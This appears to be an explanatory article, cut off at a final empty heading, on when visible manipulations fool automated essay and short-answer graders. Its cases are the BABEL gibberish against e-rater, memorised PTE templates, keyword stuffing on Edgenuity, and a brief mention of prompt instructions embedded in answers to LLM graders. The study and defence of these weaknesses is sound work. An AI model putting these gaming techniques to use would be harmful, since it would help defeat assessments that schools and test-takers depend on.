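# When Conspicuous Input Manipulations Are Realistic Attacks on Automated Graders and Classifiers

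## How an input manipulation comes to count as an attack

Automated graders and classifiers are programs that assign a score or label to an input, such as a mark to an exam answer, "spam" to an email, or "stop sign" to a patch of a camera image. Schools, companies and governments use them because people don't have time to review every input. The people who supply the inputs often want a particular score or label, and a branch of computer science called adversarial machine learning studies how they might get it. Much of that research concerns changes too small for a person to see, but many inputs that fool these programs would look wrong to anyone who glanced at them.

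A teacher would immediately reject an essay that strings together sentences about the words in the exam question but never answers it. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), almost all the scoring models gave computer-generated essays of this kind at least 60% of the available range of marks. Language models used as graders have a similar weakness. In the shared evaluation exercise described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), most automated evaluators gave lower scores to answers unrelated to the question, but these scores were still far above the zero such answers deserve.

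This flaw in the program becomes a security problem when somebody has a reason to write the nonsense essay, can submit it to the grader, and keeps the mark afterwards. Reasons are easy to find. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), for example, deals with the tricks that test takers in medical education commonly try when they are unsure of the answer. It is harder to say whether they would keep the mark, because that depends as much on the people and procedures around the program as on the program itself.

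### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make an automated system err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses essentially this definition and stresses that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because it has some special property. Usage is not quite settled. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample and often imperceptible to people, while *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) treats imperceptibility as a common misunderstanding of the term. The nonsense essay is adversarial under the broader definition. It is also anomalous, meaning that a human reviewer who looked at it would recognise it as abnormal. If a pupil falls ill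 and hands in half a sentence, that input is anomalous but not adversarial.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can do and must avoid. The attacker's goal may be targeted, where only one particular error will do (this essay must get a top mark), or untargeted, where any error will do (this photograph must be labelled as anything except what it is). Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether the attacker could get what they want without any labelling error, for example by knocking a stop sign over. If so, studying labelling errors probably misses the real threat.

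Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which input changes will most degrade its performance. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, which helps the attacker considerably, while others return only the final label. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that ordinary users have, and it reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

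The threat model should include the number of attempts an attacker can make, because it is easy to send a thousand queries to a web service that answers anyone, while a pupil may hand in only one script. This number matters even for well-informed attackers. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the models' parameters. They advised that systems stop answering anyone who has sent several bad inputs.

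The last part is whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If attackers commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train a new model on them. The defender has no fixed pattern to collect when attackers instead fit their inputs to a finished model. Email spam has alternated between these two situations for decades. In an exam, the grader usually exists before the pupil writes anything, but a pupil who can neither inspect nor query it gets little benefit from moving second.

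### The standard perturbation test

Most academic work on defences fixes all these parts in one way. The attacker receives an ordinary input, usually a photograph, and may change it only within a small mathematical distance. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

and the researcher then reports how often the attack works:

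$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\}\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The change $\delta$ is a list of the same length, which the attacker adds to $x$ value by value. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, so "arg max" selects the change that makes the loss largest. In the second line, $f$ gives the model's label, the term in braces is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images drawn from the data distribution $D$. One minus this average is the model's robust accuracy.

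The distance limit sits under the "arg max". The size of a change is its $p$-norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the rules permit. With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single value, and by convention $p=0$ counts how many values changed at all. A common limit is $p=\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets every pixel value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

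This has proved to be a hard problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, models classify close to 100% of unaltered images correctly, but the best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) got only 74% right under attack at the 8/255 limit. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described the problem as largely unsolved. The test also remains in use. *VoteAlign* (November 2026) evaluates detectors against a white-box attacker with a limit of 3/255.

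The limit $\epsilon$ is supposed to represent what a person would fail to notice, but it does this badly, which is a problem for security. Hardly anyone would notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the shift changes the values along every sharp edge between black and white by the full 255 steps, about thirty times the usual limit.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pixel $p$-norms match what people notice. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step, and submitted the picture when they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. Two of the changes each altered 288 red colour values in a picture of a cat. The median participant noticed the change at step 37 when the values were around the eyes, and at step 62 when they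 were scattered at random. At any given step the two changes are the same size under every $p$-norm, so no choice of $p$ and threshold can match what people noticed in both cases. Participants had also seen the clean picture, which a real inspector often has not. Of the 27 well-cited attack papers in the study's survey that used pixel norms, half did so because other papers had.

The limit also allows some changes that alter what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on the test would also level off near 90%. In roughly one image in ten, the "small" change meant that the original label no longer fitted.

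Rando and colleagues defend the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and as a well-defined problem on which researchers can at least measure progress. That seems fair, but a small experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows how far the test is from sufficient. They took the best defence then available for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its distance limit. When they altered background pixels freely and left the digit readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of 6 queries and with no knowledge of the model. They also describe an attacker who changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until one is misclassified. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

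### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues replace the distance limit with the attacker's action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker is able and willing to submit. They distinguish five types of action space.

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker has to start from a given input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect, even by comparison with the original. A hypothetical example is a hacked printer that adds invisible specks to ballots before voters get them.
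- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The starting point is again given, but any change is fine as long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, since the fight is still watchable.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input. Suppose cameras look for the faces of a banned group while guards watch the entrance. A group member can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face.
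- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malicious software has to run.
- *Unconstrained input.* Anything goes. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can hold up whatever works.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would need to make a change people cannot notice, and found no compelling case. Subtlety would often help an attacker, for example by providing deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who could not manage an invisible change could use a visible one. The paper calls its scenarios sketches, and failing to find an example does not prove that none exists. Evtimov and colleagues reached the same view after working on systems in use: most relevant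 attackers cannot make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and those who can are not limited to tiny changes. *SoK* (2024), a later survey that adopts the 2018 paper's five categories, reports that researchers at first studied mainly indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations and have more recently extended their work to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) provides a later possible example of the missing case. In its scenario, an attacker who controls a ballot printer adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine-learning ballot reader counts it as filled. Voters handle every ballot, so visible marks would expose the scheme. Strictly, voters have no clean copy for comparison, and the noise need only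 pass as normal printing, which is closer to the non-suspicious category. But the other candidates' clean bubbles are on the same sheet, which is close to having the original. The paper tested the attack only on models trained for the study, not on any system used in elections. A hand count of the same ballots would presumably recover the votes.

Rando and colleagues note that research on language models almost always sets no distance limit on the attacker. This includes research on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material a language model processes in order to change what the model does with it.

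Without the limit, somebody must say what the right label is. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, provided every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird or plainly showed a bicycle. The attacker won if the model confidently gave the other answer. The nonsense essay meets that standard because every teacher agrees on the mark and the machine gives a different one.

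### Where a person stands

Which action space applies depends mostly on people, and first on where in the process they are involved. A guard at a door sees the input before or just as the machine decides. In exam scoring, a person may work alongside the machine. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe this for the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. One human rater and e-rater, an automated essay scorer, both mark the essay, and if they disagree, a second human reads it. The final score comes from the humans, so fooling the machine alone gains nothing. Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and machine scores instead. In that case, fooling the machine changes the result, though the human score limits how much.

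A person may also see only a sample of the answers. According to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine first scores written answers on the state's tests, and at least 25% of them then go to human scorers. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows that these include a random sample, answers the engine scores with low confidence, and answers it flags as odd. Hays Free Press lists heavy slang and mostly duplicated text among the triggers. A strange answer may therefore be much more likely to be reviewed than an ordinary one. But if the engine scores it with high confidence and doesn't flag it, its chance of review may be lower than the 25% figure suggests.

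How many people look at the inputs depends partly on cost. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Texas hired roughly 15,000 human scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

Review on appeal starts only when someone complains. Texas families can ask for a rescore and pay no fee if the score changes, which protects a pupil whom the engine marked too low. A pupil who tricked the engine into giving a high mark will not ask for one. Appeal is a stronger safeguard when the error hurts somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. A stranger who gets the ticket can contest it, and the trick then achieves little because it has led a person to check the photograph. A cheque altered to fool a bank's reading software is similarly exposed once a teller compares the image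 with the amount paid.

Sometimes no person is present. The thief with the stolen phone only has to get past the phone, and remote identity checks can come close to this. NIST reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. Staff at a counter would probably notice a mask. The 80,000 figure covers only detected attempts, so it does not show how many others succeeded.

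Whose side the person is on also matters. The guard opposes the attacker, while the audience for the illegal boxing stream is a willing partner and will put up with a badly cropped picture as long as the fight is visible. Bystanders are in between. When someone posts an intimate picture of another person to harass them, and alters it to get past a filter, the people who come across it are neither helping the attacker nor guarding the site, but they must still be able to recognise the victim for the attack to work.

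Even when the machine stays the same, the attacker's action space depends on who else sees the input and what they check. With guards at the entrance, the banned group needs non-suspicious disguises. Without guards, its action space is unconstrained, and it can use any disguise the camera accepts, however conspicuous. If the guard also compares each visitor with the photograph that the system returns, the disguise has to fool both, and the guard may be harder to fool. Similarly, a recorded command that sets off a voice assistant has to sound innocent if the owner is in the room, but can sound like anything if the house is empty. The nonsense essay is an unconstrained input when only a machine reads it. If a teacher might read it too, the pupil has to either write something that passes for an honest attempt or risk being caught.

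### Four questions for every case

Whether a conspicuous manipulation is a realistic attack on a particular system comes down to four questions.

1. Who looks? The review rate is the share of inputs that a person actually examines. It matters at what stage they do so, whether odd inputs reach them more often than others, and whether they have any wish to stop the attacker.

2. What do they notice? The notice rate is the chance that a person who examines a manipulated input recognises it as manipulated. It depends on how much time they have, whether they are looking for trouble, and whether they see the same thing the machine sees. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people read a random quarter of the answers and recognise nine in ten of the manipulated ones. The manipulation then still gets through 77.5% of the time.

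3. What does the attack cost, and what does it risk? Attacker effort covers time, money, skill and access to the system. Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging a defence by how much effort it forces on the attacker relative to what the attacker stands to gain, and real attackers rarely bother with the gradient calculations of the research literature when something cruder works. Risk can matter more than effort. A website that bans an account after one prohibited upload has made the second attempt expensive, however cheap the first one was.

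4. How does the test differ from the live system? The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the result a study counts as success, and studies count different things. Deployment conditions are the live system's preprocessing, filters, human review, penalties and limits on repeated attempts, and a laboratory test often leaves most of them out. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out that ordinary image compression can erase a subtle manipulation before the model ever receives it. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 manipulated ballot images and found that the attacks that worked best on screen were not the ones that worked best on paper. The live system can also be the weaker of the two. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the vulnerabilities often lay in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, where a test of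 any single model would have missed them.

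## Nonsense essays scored by e-rater

E-rater is the essay-scoring program of ETS (Educational Testing Service), the American company that runs the GRE and the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require of foreign applicants. Automated scoring is appealing because there are so many essays to mark. According to ETS's *RD Connections 21*, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote two essays each, for a total of over 1.3 million.

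In 2014 Les Perelman, who had long directed writing programmes at MIT, worked with three undergraduates on a program that generates fluent gibberish. E-rater gave the gibberish high marks. ETS researchers responded with a detector that recognised it every time in their tests. Neither side thinks a student could produce such text in an exam room, but they disagree about whether students could gain from milder manipulation.

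### How e-rater turned an essay into a score

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the version of e-rater that Perelman's team had in mind. This version measures ten features of the text, not its meaning. The features tend to accompany good writing and serve as proxies for the qualities a human marker would judge directly.

Four of the features are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program finds grammar errors by looking for neighbouring words that appear together much less often in edited English than expected. The organisation feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. The development feature measures the average length of those parts. Two more features measure how rare the words are and how many letters they have. The last two compare the essay's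 vocabulary with that of essays on the same question that people have marked.

The score is a weighted average, stretched to fit the marking scale:

$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the essay's value on feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are that feature's mean and standard deviation, so the fraction measures how far the essay is above or below average on that feature. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human marker's. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, and the two features that compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question together had 15% of the weight on average. No term in the sum depends on whether a sentence is true or follows from the one before it.

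Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of essay length, but length still affects the error rates. For each rate, the program adds one to the error count, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Before the logarithm, an error-free essay of 250 words has a rate of 1/250 and an error-free essay of 1,000 words has a rate of 1/1,000, which counts as cleaner writing. Attali and Burstein also point out that a program that used only length would agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other. Longer honest essays are usually better, so testing agreement on honest essays cannot show how the program would score an essay padded for length.

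Separate checks inside e-rater flag essays that it should not score, such as those that are off topic, very repetitive or mostly copied from the question. ETS calls these flags advisories. In high-stakes tests, an essay with an advisory typically goes to a human reader.

One of these checks came from ETS's own attempt to fool e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing specialists, linguists and computing experts for essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Undeserved high scores were easier to get, and at the time repeating the same paragraphs was enough. According to Cal State LA's summary, human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater came within a point of the readers on 65%. Powers, Burstein and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail as the sole marker in a high-stakes test. A later summary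 by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), *Stumping e-rater*, adds that newer versions flag such repetition and send the essay to human raters without a machine score.

Pupils could find the same trick on their own. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports that a Virginia boy tested his school's ETS scoring system with an essay that opened with one sentence repeated many times, and got the top mark. This is a single anecdote from a group that campaigns on testing, but it fits ETS's own findings.

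### The BABEL experiment

Perelman's team called its program the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, BABEL returns an essay full of rare words in more or less regular sentences. A typical line is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the team built it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

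This was a black-box attack, because the team had ETS's published account of e-rater's features but no access to the software. Perelman says in *BABEL Generator* that ETS would grant access only if it could review anything he wrote about the results. The team instead paid to use Score It Now, a practice website that sets the two kinds of GRE essay question and returns e-rater's score.

BABEL normally generated essays of about 500 words. To get longer ones, the team generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Perelman collected 38 scores on a scale of 1 to 6, and none was below 4. Longer essays tended to score higher. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

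| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The team did not vary length in a controlled way, and 38 is a small sample. Still, all of the essays were equally meaningless, so length probably explains the difference. One additional essay of 1,071 words exceeded the site's limit and got a zero with an advisory.

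These scores are strong evidence about the scoring formula but much weaker evidence about the GRE, because the real exam had a human reader and the practice site did not. A cheat would also gain nothing from a high practice score. A student would struggle to produce even a rough imitation of the top-scoring essays in the exam, because writing 950 words in the 30 minutes allowed for a GRE essay means typing about 32 words a minute without a pause.

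### The ETS detector

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, repeated the experiment at ETS on a far larger scale. They took 100 real questions from five writing tasks, generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each, and scored them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5, and none set off an advisory. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar lowered many scores to 3 on three of the tasks but made little or no difference on the other two. Perelman notes that one of these two was probably the TOEFL task that asks for a comparison of two sources, where almost all the gibberish still got a 5.

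The researchers then compared each feature's values in BABEL essays and in honest ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{BABEL}}(x) - F_{\text{honest}}(x)\right|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of essays whose value on the feature is at most $x$. $D$ ranges from 0, when the two groups have identical values, to 1, when they do not overlap. For vocabulary rarity, $D$ was 1.00 on all five tasks, so the BABEL essays lay entirely outside the range of what examinees wrote. For mechanics, such as spelling, $D$ was between 0.21 and 0.37, because good students also make few mistakes.

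This explains both why the attack worked and why it was easy to detect. E-rater's formula gives credit for rare words but has no term for whether anybody writes like that, which is all a detector has to check. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, on e-rater's own features. The training set held 165,070 essays, a little over half of them from BABEL. The genuine essays had similar e-rater scores, so the classifier could not tell the groups apart by score alone. It made no mistakes on 41,260 further essays.

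The same generator, BABEL, wrote the nonsense essays for both training and testing, so the 100% result shows that the classifier learned to recognise BABEL's output rather than nonsense in general. The researchers say much the same. They also tried a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together, which separated the groups well on four tasks but left considerable overlap on the fifth.

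A detector for a real exam must also avoid flagging honest students, so the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests. Their abstract reports 76 flags, all on essays that human raters had scored 1 or marked unscorable. But the paper's detailed results show 76 flags for one task and 90 in total, of which 58 were on unscorable essays, 31 on essays scored 1, and one on an essay scored 2. On either count, the false alarm rate is at most about one essay in 4,800. The run doesn't measure how many cheats the detector would catch, because nobody supposes that examinees had been submitting BABEL essays.

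*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023) describes a new advisory that would send the essay to a second human in a high-stakes test. For a practice site with no human raters, the paper suggests reporting a score of zero. ETS patented the method, with Cahill, Chodorow and Flor as the named inventors.

### Is there a version a student could use?

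Perelman calls the advisory "a solution in search of a problem", because no examinee has BABEL in the exam room. Cahill and colleagues had already conceded that students were unlikely to write such text, even from memory. Perelman argues that the underlying weakness remains, because students can memorise long, rare words and pad their sentences, and e-rater will "almost certainly" fail to detect this.

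On the first point I think the record mostly favours Perelman, with one qualification.

Human raters had already given almost every flagged essay the lowest possible mark, so the advisory changes very little where humans read every essay. However, the one flagged essay that Cahill and colleagues print is a misspelled summary of a passage about flatworms, with "perusing" where one would expect "reading" and "characteristic predators" where the passage presumably had "natural" ones. It looks as though a person or software had replaced ordinary words with fancier synonyms. If so, the detector caught a cruder manipulation related to BABEL's in a real exam.

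Perelman's claim about long words has had one direct test. In 2014 Isaac Bejar and colleagues at ETS took real GRE essays and replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms, as a student might do after memorising a personal list of substitutions. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary, 80 to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, which is fair, but it does not show that replacing more words would raise scores. BABEL replaces practically everything and also adds clean spelling, stock transitions and, in the top-scoring essays, double length. Neither experiment tested something in between, such as perhaps thirty memorised words and an extra page of padding, which is probably what a coached student would attempt.

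Better evidence that e-rater overvalues memorised passages comes from ETS. Perelman quotes a 2012 study by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali in which e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China an average of more than half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested a possible explanation, which is that coaching schools have students memorise large chunks of text. Human raters mark down a chunk they recognise as slightly off topic, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure. This is a conjecture, and Perelman mentions another possible explanation, that e-rater misses many errors with "a" and "the", which would also favour Mandarin speakers. According to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), ETS researchers had separately tested "shell" language, the all-purpose phrases that hold an argument together, and concluded that the GRE scorer could handle it.

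Experiments on other scoring models cover part of the range between ten swapped words and total gibberish. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* altered up to a quarter of an essay by adding song lyrics, false statements, repeated sentences and the like, and scored the results with five research models. EASE, an open-source scorer, gave roughly 80% of the altered essays a higher score than the originals, while a neural network called LSTM-MoT did so for fewer than 10%. Scores for the BABEL gibberish also varied by model. A scorer built on the language model BERT gave it at least 87% of the maximum mark on all eight questions, while another, SkipFlow, never gave it more than half. An attack that works on one scorer may therefore fail on another, and a student has no way to find out which kind is marking the exam.

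The toolkit also included a survey of 200 people, which gives a rough idea of the notice rate. About 92% of them marked an essay down when it contained song lyrics, while 72% did so for repeated sentences and 69% for shuffled ones. The participants could compare the altered essay with the original or its score, which an examiner cannot do, but they were not trained examiners.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, then asked why such models are so easy to fool. They found that a fraction of the words largely determined the score, regardless of context. When they deleted the least influential quarter of the words, the BERT-based scorer kept 95% of its agreement with human markers. They proposed using detectors to choose which essays a person should read, much as ETS does with advisories. These results came before schools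 and companies began using large language models as graders. Those models have other weaknesses, such as following instructions that a student writes into the answer.

### What a human reader leaves to gain

On the GRE, a human reader limits how much a test-taker can gain by fooling e-rater. Under the rule on ETS's website in March 2020, which Perelman quotes, one trained person and e-rater each scored the essay. If the two scores closely agreed, the final score was their average. If not, a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. This gave e-rater more influence than the arrangement ETS researchers described in 2014, in which the final score came from the humans alone.

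Write $h$ for the first human score, $m$ for e-rater's score and $t$ for the largest gap that counts as close agreement. As long as $m$ is no more than $t$ above $h$, the final score is

$$\frac{h+m}{2} \;\le\; h + \frac{t}{2}$$

so e-rater can add at most half the permitted gap. Suppose, for illustration, that $t$ is one point. A BABEL essay with a 1 from the human and a 5 from e-rater goes to a second human and ends up with about a 1. A padded but sensible essay with a 3 from the human and a 4 from e-rater comes out at 3.5. The rule stops the conspicuous manipulation completely and lets the modest one keep half a point. Perelman's worry about coaching survives, then, but the prize is small, and the student still has to write something that a human reader will give a 3.

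The TOEFL had similar protection. *Test-takers have a say* (Zhang, Hoang et al., 2023) reports that at least one person marked every speaking and writing answer and that human markers had the most influence on the score. IELTS, a competing English test, used only human markers. The Duolingo English Test and Pearson's PTE Academic left the scoring to machines, so a student who fooled the program could expect to keep all the extra marks.

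### Memorised templates in PTE Academic

PTE Academic, an English test for university and visa applicants, includes an essay of 200 to 300 words. A template is a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies distribute templates online, so an attacker only has to memorise one and needs no technical skill or access to the scorer. In the Pearson report *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) call memorised scripts by far the most common way people try to game the test.

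Template essays are harder for a person to spot than BABEL essays. Hughes and Clesham admit that a single template can look convincingly relevant even to an expert. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, describe how raters tend to give the first such essay the benefit of the doubt and recognise the template only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. Whether a template essay looks anomalous may therefore depend on how many similar essays the reader has seen.

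Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often raters notice templates. Two raters each read 4,000 responses and noted whether they saw any template. At least one rater saw a template in 3,302 responses, and in 910 of those (28%) the other did not. Some of the disagreement must come from borderline cases, since raters differ over how much borrowed phrasing is too much. Even so, the raters noticed templates much less reliably than one could assume they would notice BABEL essays.

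Since 2022 Pearson has used an automatic detector that compares each response with known templates and gives it a "gaming score" between 0 and 1. Originally, a response that scored above a set threshold got zero marks without any human involvement. Because a false alarm could deny an honest applicant a university place, Pearson set the threshold for high precision and accepted lower recall. Samant and colleagues report a test on 106 essays, 55 of which human raters considered heavily templated. The detector flagged 32 of the 55 and none of the others, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 58.2%. With only 32 flags, the true precision could easily be nearer 90%. In the training data, raters had not considered 4 of the 82 flagged essays heavily templated, although all four contained template text.

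The recall figure also goes out of date quickly. After Pearson released its first model, the detection rate fell steadily, and the researchers suspected that test takers had changed templates. New responses and social media posts confirmed this, with influencers telling their followers that the "algorithm had changed". Detections jumped with each new release, then declined again. A single examinee gets few attempts and little feedback, but people who sell templates can pool the experience of thousands of customers, which gives them something close to the repeated queries of a laboratory attack.

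It also makes a falling number of flags hard to interpret. Slides on PTE from NEAS, an Australian quality-assurance body for English teaching, present the decline as a sign that test takers were behaving better. The later paper from Pearson's own researchers attributes a decline to new templates, but also reports some real improvement. Online advice increasingly warns that a template alone will not earn a high score and that candidates must write on the topic in correct English, so the easiest way to fool the scorer is starting to resemble learning English.

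Pearson has since brought people back into the process. Hughes and Clesham announced a layer of human review for 2024, and *more on templates and human raters*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, explains that raters receive the results of the automatic checks to help them decide. In July 2025 Pearson (2025) said that AI would work alongside human experts to better detect copied or unoriginal responses. Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic*, which covers tests taken after 7 August 2025, still describes the exam as AI-scored but says that humans will contribute to the scores on some questions, though never for pronunciation or fluency. It does not give a review rate. For responses that people read, the automatic checks should raise the notice rate, because a rater who can see the match with a known template no longer has to remember having read it.

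## Keyword lists and inserted words in short-answer grading

A short-answer question asks for anything from a phrase to a few sentences, and the grader should give credit for content even if the English is clumsy. Much of this work is homework, which, unlike the GRE, has no second examiner. Only the teacher can check the program's grading, and in the best-known case few teachers seem to have done so.

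### The Edgenuity word lists

At the start of the 2020 school year, Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online platform that supplies lessons to schools and grades the work. According to The Verge's *These students figured out their tests were graded by AI* (2020), the grade arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, so his mother, the historian Dana Simmons, knew no teacher had read them. Edgenuity also showed the correct answers at the end of each assignment, and from these she guessed the program was searching for particular words. Lazare began to write two sentences followed by a list of any words that seemed relevant, and he then got full marks on every assignment.

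The education blog Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020) reprints one of these answers. The question was how Constantinople's location helped it grow rich. The answer starts with two sensible sentences about a trading hub between two seas and two continents, and ends with "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". A teacher might well have given the two sentences most of the marks, but would almost certainly have noticed the list.

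Other students made even less effort. Two at different high schools often pasted the question into the answer box, and one of them got full credit "pretty much every time" for a semester. Another, who said he would otherwise have failed Algebra 2, usually found the expected keywords online and put only three in each answer so that his scores would not look too good. His method took slightly more effort than pasting the question, but a person reading the answers would be much less likely to notice it.

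Edgenuity did not respond to The Verge, but its help pages described the scoring. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule for some questions, which gave an answer zero if it contained none of the keywords and 100 per cent if it contained at least one. On other questions, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer included. If "trade" was on the keyword list for the Constantinople question and the first rule applied, Lazare's two sentences would have earned full marks without the extra words.

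In a statement to the radio programme *Here & Now*, reported by Curmudgucation, the company said that the algorithm was not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers, "only to provide scoring guidance". Teachers could open any answer and change its grade, but pupils received the algorithm's score as their grade, and it stood unless a teacher changed it. Most of the eight students who spoke to The Verge had never seen a teacher do so, and neither had Simmons, although one student had heard of others getting caught.

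Eight students' accounts aren't enough to estimate the review rate in the more than 20,000 schools that used the platform. They do show that the trick worked on a live system, with immediate feedback and almost no effort, so there is no question of whether a laboratory result would carry over to deployment. A developer familiar with Edgenuity estimated that short answers made up less than 5% of its course content, which limited what students could gain.

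### One question, three markers

An invented example shows how a keyword grader goes wrong in both directions. Suppose the question is "Why does the handle of a metal spoon get hot when the other end is in soup?" and the keywords are *heat*, *metal*, *conduction* and *particles*. Under the proportional rule,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{keywords found in the answer}}{\text{keywords on the list}}$$

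The table compares this rule with the at-least-one rule, a teacher and a basic grammar check.

| Answer | Proportional rule | At-least-one rule | Teacher | Grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The hot end makes the bits next to it jiggle, and they pass the jiggling up to the top." | 0% | 0% | Correct, in a child's words | No errors |
| The question, pasted in | 25% | 100% | No answer at all | No errors |
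| "The soup makes the spoon hot. It goes up to the handle. Heat metal conduction energy particles transfer." | 100% | 100% | Little credit, and an obvious word list | Last sentence has no verb |
| "The soup makes the spoon hot by heat, metal, conduction, energy, particles and transfer." | 100% | 100% | Little credit, and still an obvious word list | No errors |

The pupil can get the list past the grammar check by adding some commas and an "and". The check would also flag the one-word answer "conduction", which many teachers would accept. If the teacher reads the four answers, she can easily grade them all.

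### Measuring how far a grader can be gamed

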